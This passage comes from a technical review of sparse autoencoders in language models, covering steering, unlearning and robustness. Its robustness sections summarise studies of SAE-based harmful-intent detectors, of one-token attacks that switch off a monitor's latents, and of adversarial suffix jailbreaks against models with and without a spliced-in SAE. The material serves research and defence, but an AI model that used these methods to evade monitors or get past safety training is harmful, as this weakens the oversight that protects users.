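Jørgensen and Hansen's results aren't directly comparable with LoRA's, because they used new concepts but took LoRA's score from the old ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

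When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed, so the rest of the SAE's overall deficit must come largely from answers that ignored the instruction or read badly. They call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in production.

An SAE can do better than a mean difference if the edit combines many latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four published selection methods that compare latents' activity on examples of wanted and unwanted output, rank the latents by a statistic and keep the top k. No method kept improving as k grew from 100 to 1,500. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of these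 sets steered better than the top 100.

They suggest that feature splitting is one cause, because some of the latents that share a concept may rank low even though they would help. Their remedy adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, with less weight the weaker the resemblance. The last column below gives the range across the four methods with this addition:

| Task and host model | No steering | Mean difference | Probe direction | SAE methods |
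|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts, Llama-2-7B | 38.1% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 68.6–71.3% |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 38.2% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 47.3–66.9% |
| Less toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 62.8% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 74.5–85.3% |
| Knowledge conflicts, Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 59.5–60.1% |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B | 38.5% | 42.5% | 44.8% | 46.4–50.5% |
| Less toxic text, Gemma-2-2B | 62.5% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 73.3–75.5% |

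The SAE methods beat the mean difference in five of the six rows and roughly tied with it in the other. This is the best evidence that using an SAE can produce a better direction than using the same labelled examples alone. However, Liu and colleagues compared the SAE methods only with other ways of editing activations, not with prompting or fine-tuning. The edits also need labelled examples, and a sum of a hundred or more latents is much harder to explain than one labelled latent.

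### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If a latent's label predicted its effect on the model's behaviour, SAEs with more interpretable latents should be better for steering. Wang and colleagues trained the 90 SAEs mentioned earlier to test this. They scored interpretability with SAEBench's automated interpretation test on 1,000 latents per SAE. To measure steering, they sampled 100 of those latents and tested them at six strengths, using AxBench's instructions and scoring.

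They then compared every pair of SAEs, scoring a pair +1 if the more interpretable SAE also steered better and −1 if it steered worse. The average score, called Kendall's τ, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the rankings by interpretability and by steering agreed on 65% of pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on half.

The relationship was weaker in less sparse SAEs. Among those with about 50 active latents, τ was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and 320, and was slightly but not significantly negative at 520 and above. Jørgensen and Hansen later found that sparsity made little difference to how well their relabelled latents steered, so sparsity may matter less once the labels are good.

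Wang and colleagues also proposed their own way to choose latents. They amplify a latent and measure how much this changes

C = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

where p₁ to pₖ are the k highest next-token probabilities. They favour latents that change C the most, in either direction. Unlike Arad and colleagues' output score, this measure ignores which tokens become more likely.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
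|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The averages in the last row are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than those in the row above. Wang and colleagues report a larger average gain, 52.52%, perhaps because they averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also tried several sets of latents for each SAE and kept the set that steered best, which can inflate the scores.

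They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective latents, because τ was −0.07 after selection. But this figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the resulting steering score. If selection raises a poorly interpretable SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40, the second has the smaller percentage gain but still steers better. The result therefore supports only the weaker claim that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help.

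### The same latent in different contexts

A label usually describes the text on which a latent is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied the other side, by removing the same latent in many contexts and recording how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed:

Δ = scores(reconstruction without the latent) − scores(reconstruction)

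In three SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the changes from a single latent rarely all pointed in roughly the same direction, so few latents had one fixed effect.

Hoang and colleagues explain some of the variation by distinguishing value-like latents, which carry a fact such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, a sequence appears twice in a string of random words, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. Removing a latent that supports this copying makes "enlarged" less likely in one prompt and an unrelated word less likely in the next.

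Pointer-like latents mostly had scattered effects. Value-like latents had more orderly effects, but these were still usually spread over several directions. A latent could therefore matter to the output and be correctly labelled "copies the word after an earlier match", even though amplifying it doesn't make the same word more likely every time.

A latent's label can be right even if removing the latent has different effects in different prompts. Removing a "Paris" latent might lower the score of "France" in one prompt and "Louvre" in another, and both effects would fit the label. The study measures removal, and amplifying a latent far beyond its usual range may have other effects. Even so, testing an edit on a single prompt gives a researcher little evidence about what it will do on others.

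### Removing a cue from a classifier

Some edits are meant to remove something. The probe discussed earlier tells nurses from doctors partly by their gender. In a simple version, the first number in an activation represents profession (positive for nurses), the second represents gender (positive for women), and the probe adds the two. A male nurse with the activation (0.4, −1.2) scores −0.8, so the probe classifies him as a doctor.

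An SAE has a "man" latent along (0, −1), which misses the first 0.5 of the signal and so has a value of 0.7. Ablating it gives (0.4, −0.5) and a score of −0.1, which is closer but still wrong. With texts labelled by gender, a developer could instead find the gender direction g, of length one, and remove everything along it:

x′ = x − (x·g)g

This gives (0.4, 0), and the probe now gets the answer right. Both edits have a side effect if gender and profession overlap in the activations, because removing one also removes some of the other.

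The Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit closed only about a sixth to a third of the gap to a probe trained on unbiased data, as measured by SCR, the SAEBench metric for this task. SCR's faults make this a rough guide at best. SCR also uses gender labels to choose the latents, and a developer who has those labels can instead use the direct method above or rebalance the training data.

An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what the cue is. For a linear probe with weights w, a latent with activation z and decoder direction d contributes z(w·d) to the score. The "man" latent contributes −0.7 here, so it would stand out in a list of the largest contributions, and a reader who saw its label could work out what was wrong.

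### Unlearning

Unlearning means making a trained model lose specific knowledge, such as how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Jørgensen and Hansen cite several attempts to do this with SAEs and describe it as steering in the negative direction. Ablating a latent removes only the part of the signal that the SAE has captured. Clamping the latent to a negative value goes further, but doing so on every token would also disturb unrelated text. A more careful edit clamps the latent only where it is active.

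The benchmarks above give little evidence of how well this works, because AxBench scores methods on adding concepts. Wu and colleagues do cite a favourable case from 2024, in which researchers used an SAE to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. No other method in that comparison was better at both preventing them and preserving the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues' edits to reduce toxic text also beat the rival steering methods. They checked for side effects with a fluency score based on short word sequences, which wouldn't reveal a loss of knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, their edits lowered this score slightly, from 4.11 to about 4.00, while the mean difference left it unchanged.

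Neither case is unlearning in the full sense, because the model's weights stay the same. Anyone who can run the model without the edit gets the old behaviour back. A fair test would compare the SAE edit with fine-tuning for unlearning, and measure the model's remaining performance on the forbidden topic, neighbouring topics and everything else.

### Weight regularisation and steering success

Instead of searching for steerable latents, researchers can try to train an SAE that has more of them. Jedryszek and Crook reported that penalising large weights roughly doubled steering success on Pythia-70M. They took 300 live latents from an ordinary TopK SAE and 300 from a regularised one, and amplified each on three prompts. They used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the output had become more closely related to the latent's description. By this measure, steering succeeded in 57 of 900 texts (6.3%) for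 the ordinary SAE and 72 of 555 (13.0%) for the regularised one.

The second total is smaller because Jedryszek and Crook left out 115 of the 300 regularised latents, which had no valid description. Counting those latents as failures gives 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and most of the improvement disappears. The ordinary SAE also has nearly ten times as many live latents, so it probably contains far more that work.

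The rank correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success rose from 0.06 to 0.14, so the score is still a weak predictor of which latents will steer. The baseline was an SAE without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether either SAE steers better than a prompt or a mean-difference vector.

### When an SAE could still be preferable

One reason to use an SAE is a lack of labelled examples. Arad and colleagues' selection method needs none, and at layer 31 it scored higher than ReFT-r1, which is trained on examples, although on fewer concepts. But prompting needs no examples either and scored more than twice as high. A steering direction can also be generated from a description of the concept alone. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to do this, using thousands of ReFT-r1 directions as training data. On new concepts, the directions scored 0.415 for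 Gemma-2-2B and 0.466 for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, compared with 0.151 and 0.191 for the SAEs. The case for an SAE is stronger when nobody can describe the concept in advance, as when OpenAI's researchers amplified about 1,000 latents to find the ones behind emergent misalignment.

Another possible reason to use an SAE is that many edits can share one dictionary, though this saves less money than it might seem. Wu and colleagues put the cost of ReFT-r1 at about 0.8 cents per concept, which matches the price of generating the 144 examples, so 16,000 concepts would cost about $128 plus computing time. At the rates in earlier sections, training one SAE for 12 GPU-hours and labelling 16,000 latents would cost about $85. Wu and colleagues used ReFT-r1 to build a supervised dictionary of 16,000 concepts, and anyone can add a concept to it without retraining the rest. However, they took the concept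 names from SAE labels, so they relied on an SAE to choose the concepts. A team that can already list the edits it wants doesn't need an SAE for this.

An SAE has its clearest advantage over a mean-difference vector when an edit has to be explained, because the vector comes with no description of what else it contains. The best support comes from Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelled latents. Amplifying them produced the topic on the label almost as reliably as asking for it in a prompt, but they were the best matches from a large dictionary, and their labels were based on human tags. For ordinary latents with automatic labels, the weak correlation found by Wang and colleagues and the varied effects found by Hoang and colleagues suggest that a label is only a hypothesis about what an edit will do, and has to be tested on several prompts before anyone offers it as an explanation.

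## Robustness to shifted and hostile inputs

Most of the tests so far used inputs much like those on which researchers had trained or tuned the method. In real use, a detector meets new kinds of text, and some users may be trying to get past it. People make three separate claims when they call SAEs robust:

- A detector built on an SAE keeps working on unfamiliar data.
- The SAE's code changes little when the input changes little.
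- Splicing an SAE into the host model makes the model itself harder to mislead.

Each claim can be true without the others. A detector can survive a large change in the code if the few latents it uses stay the same. A perfectly stable code doesn't protect the host model at all if the SAE is offline. (Stability across training runs, discussed earlier, is a separate matter.)

### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

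In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE detectors spot harmful requests. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data. A plain probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, whereas a probe limited to a few SAE latents might use only the main concepts, such as danger or violence, and so work better on new prompts.

The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as requests to count the words in a harmful text. The unfamiliar test set drew on other collections and used jailbreaks and kinds of harmful-looking prompts that were absent from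 training. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

The plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts well. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

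Smith and colleagues also trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the SAE had lost relevant information. Its score was below that of a probe on the original activations by 0.001 on the training prompts, 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the further-trained SAE, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. If these scores are AUROCs, the probe on the reconstructions ranks a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about 5% of the time on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.1% for the probe on the original activations. An SAE can therefore lose information that matters on unfamiliar data, even when tests on familiar data show little loss.

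SAEs could hardly have improved on the baseline of 0.999, and the test covers only one task on one model. The result agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding under covariate shift. Goodfire's filter for Rakuten is still a reported exception, with better recall on real messages.

Smith and colleagues had also used the SAE to clean the data, which may have helped the plain probe. In an early version of the data, only the harmless set contained questions, so a latent active on question marks was among those that best separated the two classes. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The plain probe might otherwise have learned these differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. They acknowledge that simpler methods would probably have found the same flaws, given more time.

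After this project, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Besides the probing result, they cited other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering, known faults such as absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. They expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

Although Google DeepMind had given SAEs lower priority, it released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs for others to use, later that year. It uses two methods that Smith and colleagues had tried: adapting SAEs for base models to chat models with further training, and penalising latents that are active too often.

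### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to treating the probing result as evidence about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split every activation into exactly the right concepts, a probe on a few latents might not generalise to new data much better than a plain probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general.

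The question marks show how this could happen. Suppose a perfect SAE has one latent for harmful intent and another for questions, and every harmless training prompt is a question while no harmful one is. Both latents separate the training prompts perfectly, so a probe trained on them could rely on either. If it uses the question latent, it will miss every harmful question. A person who reads the latents' descriptions could remove that latent, and Marks considers a probe with this kind of human selection a fairer test of interpretability. Smith and colleagues had already listed a similar explanation. They also suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that their SAEs might have missed or distorted the relevant ones.

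One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the change of priority was based on all the evidence. Developers need to detect harmful intent, so if usefulness is the justification for SAEs, performing worse than a linear probe on this task counts against them. This researcher would have accepted a small gap, but thought the large one suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

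Marks's objection applies to probes on a few latents, but not to the probe on the reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe on its output would perform as well as one on the activations. The drop of 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts is therefore a fault of these SAEs. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs specifically.

The two sides also disagreed about where SAEs might still be needed. Another of the DeepMind researchers had come to see SAEs as one unsupervised technique among many, like clustering, and thought it unclear whether they suggest better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs. Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in cases where no available data distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour. In the earlier example of nurses and doctors, a developer could remove the latents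 described as gender without collecting any gender labels. He conceded that deleting gendered words had also worked well on this task, which made it a less convincing demonstration. One participant doubted that developers would often lack the data they needed if they put as much effort into creating it as into interpretability.

### How far small changes shift the code

A detector can fail on new data even if the SAE's code is stable, so the code needs its own test. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token in short texts, most of them 5 to 30 tokens long, and compared the codes before and after. They used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. Their main measure was

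overlap = (number of latents among the k most active both times) / k

On Gemma-2-9B, a token chosen to disrupt the code reduced its overlap with the original code to roughly 20–30%. A token chosen to imitate an unrelated text could nearly double the overlap with that text's code. Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual latents on or off. Among latents that differed between the two texts, they succeeded with over 60%, and with about 90% when switching latents off. They could switch off even latents with clear, well-documented meanings, so a monitor that relies on one latent may be easy to evade.

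Ordinary edits had less effect. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap was between 66% and 73% for the five SAEs, and none of the individual latents the team tracked switched on or off. The set of active latents can therefore change noticeably while the ones a user cares about stay the same.

The overlap can exaggerate a change because it counts weak latents as heavily as strong ones. Suppose a text activates four latents, with values of 9, 8, 1.1 and 1. After a small edit, the two weak ones drop out and two others replace them with the same values. The overlap is only 50%, but the cosine similarity between the two codes is about 0.985. Li and colleagues found some larger changes than this. In one example, only two of the five most active latents were still in the top five after a one-token change.

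It is unclear whether the host model's activations changed as much. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the general topic or tone of each text, such as whether a news headline was about business. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and no more often in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The models' summaries of the texts also rarely reflected the altered token. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks didn't substantially change the host model's representations.

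But a linear probe measures movement along only one direction. In the earlier two-number model, a probe for French would give (3, 0.4) and (3, −5) the same score, although the two activations are far apart. The study therefore compares a broad measure of change in the SAE's code with a narrow measure of change in the host. A probe trained on the SAE's code might also have kept working. The altered tokens were chosen to disrupt the SAE, not the probes, so the probes had an easier test. A fair comparison would measure how far the activations moved and also attack a linear probe directly.

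It is also hard to decide how stable a code should be. Li and colleagues assume that changing one token usually changes the meaning only slightly. But replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review reverses its meaning, so the code should change too. The synonym test mostly avoids this problem, so its smaller shifts are the better guide to ordinary use.

A more robust host model doesn't necessarily have more stable SAE codes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares an ordinary image model with one tuned to handle blurred images. For each model, the researchers measured how similar the SAE codes for clean images were to those for blurred copies. The distribution of similarities was nearly identical in the two models, even though the tuned one was more robust.

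### Splicing in an SAE as a defence

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE can protect its host. They spliced a ready-made SAE into one middle layer of each of six language models, then gave the models about 218 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the main attack, a program searches for a string of tokens, called a suffix, that makes the model comply when added to a request. A suffix found by searching on one version of a model may not work on another, so Saiyed and colleagues searched both with and without the SAE in place. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers:

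| Host model | No SAE, suffix made for this version | With SAE, no suffix | With SAE, suffix made for the version without it | With SAE, suffix made for this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
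| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| Overall | 59.4% | 16.0% | 17.5% | 23.2% |

With the SAE, the attack's success rate fell from 59.4% to 23.2% (first and last columns). But on three of the six models, a suffix made for the version with the SAE did no better than no suffix. The low rates there show that the search for a suffix failed, and a sensible attacker would have used something else. If the attacker uses the best option in the table for each model, the SAE still cuts the average success rate substantially, from 59% to 27%.

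The evidence from other attacks is weaker. Suffixes from a second search method lowered the rate of harmful answers from models without an SAE to 20.4%, compared with 30.9% with no suffix. On 1,500 jailbreak prompts written without access to the models, the SAE's measured effect depended on how the researchers judged harm. The rate of harmful answers fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another, while a check for refusals showed no meaningful difference.

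Saiyed and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary tasks, so their models may have given few harmful answers because they were too damaged to give a useful answer to anything. Splicing caused such damage in Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's tests. Saiyed and colleagues measured "clean" behaviour by how often the models answered harmful requests that had no suffix, which can't reveal this damage.

Saiyed and colleagues' test of sparsity has the same problem. On Gemma-2-9B, suffixes made for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE had an L0 of 11 and 21.2% when it had an L0 of 310. They conclude that a sparser code disrupts attacks more, but a sparser code also reconstructs activations less accurately, and the resulting damage to the model would produce the same trend. Protection also depends on the layer. At layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, the SAE gave none, as attacks succeeded 59.6%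 of the time with it and 58.8% on the original model.

They also argue that a longer search doesn't easily defeat the defence, because suffixes made with three times as many steps did no better against the models with an SAE. But those suffixes were made for the models without an SAE, whereas a determined attacker would run the longer search on the protected model.

Saiyed and colleagues discuss how their method compares with conventional defences but don't test this experimentally. One of these defences adds random noise to the model's input embeddings, and they cite a report that it cut the success of the same kind of suffix attack on another model from 94% to 0%. Noise would also be a useful control. If random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error, added at the same layer, protected the model equally well, the protection could not be credited to the learned latents. A frozen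 SAE could serve as another control. A single SAE adds little computation when the model runs, so the defence could be worth using if it passed these tests and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Sparsity does help in some simpler classifiers. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares ordinary PCA with a sparse version in which each direction uses only a few of the input's numbers. Classifiers built on the sparse version held up better under attack, with competitive accuracy on clean data. To see why, suppose that an attacker can change each input number by at most ε. A linear score w·x can then change by at most

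ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have length one, but the attacker can change the first score by 2ε and the second by only ε. This argument doesn't apply to SAEs, because an SAE's weights usually aren't sparse even though its code is. Each latent's encoder row can use every number in the activation.

### Superposition and adversarial weakness

Researchers also use SAEs as measuring tools when they study robustness. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that cause a network to make mistakes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) develops this idea.

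Suppose one feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising one of the others by 0.1 makes the first feature look stronger by only 0.01, and the network can learn to ignore such a small amount. Raising all 100 by 0.1 makes it look stronger by 1. Features rarely combine like this in ordinary data, but an attacker can make them do so, and can then do the same at the next layer.

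Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced superposition. Because Gorton and Lewis could change either superposition or vulnerability and observe the other, their results are good evidence that each affects the other in toy models.

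Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used SAE reconstruction error as a stand-in for the count. They reasoned that activations containing more overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct. They trained TopK SAEs on versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. At the same sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed activations from the more robust versions more accurately. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a similar but small effect in a transformer, where the error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. With normalised activations, the difference was about 12%, though that figure comes from a single seed.

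Attacked images also activated more latents. In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 latents on average, while images from a strong multi-step attack activated 351. Counting active latents might therefore help detect attacks, but it would miss some, since images from a simpler one-step attack activated only 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which appeared in December 2025, challenge the idea that robust networks always have less superposition. They use an SAE to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of all the activity in the code and N is the number of neurons in the layer, then

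F = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) and superposition = F/N

If four latents have equal shares of the activity, F is 4, so in a layer of two neurons the measure is 2. If one latent has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, F falls to about 2.6 and the measure to 1.3. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues then applied adversarial training to small image classifiers. The effective number of features rose on two-class tasks, in some cases doubling, and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some. In a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, early layers lost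 up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers grew up to fourfold.

The two studies of ResNet-18 may not conflict. Gorton and Lewis used versions trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10, so features should be lost there if Bereska and colleagues' explanation is right. The studies also used different measures, and an SAE could reconstruct activations more accurately without the number of features falling. Both measures depend on the SAE. Bereska and colleagues used the same L1 weight in all their robustness experiments, and they acknowledge that this weight, the dictionary width and even the random initialization can change the count. They also say that their results don't establish whether superposition causes vulnerability.

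Even if it does, splicing in an SAE wouldn't remove the overlap. The SAE separates the features in its code, but its decoder then adds them back together in the same n numbers, where their directions still overlap. At most, the SAE filters out some weak, spurious activity, and an attacker who knows the thresholds can try to exceed them. Reducing the overlap means changing the host model, for example through adversarial training, which doesn't require an SAE.
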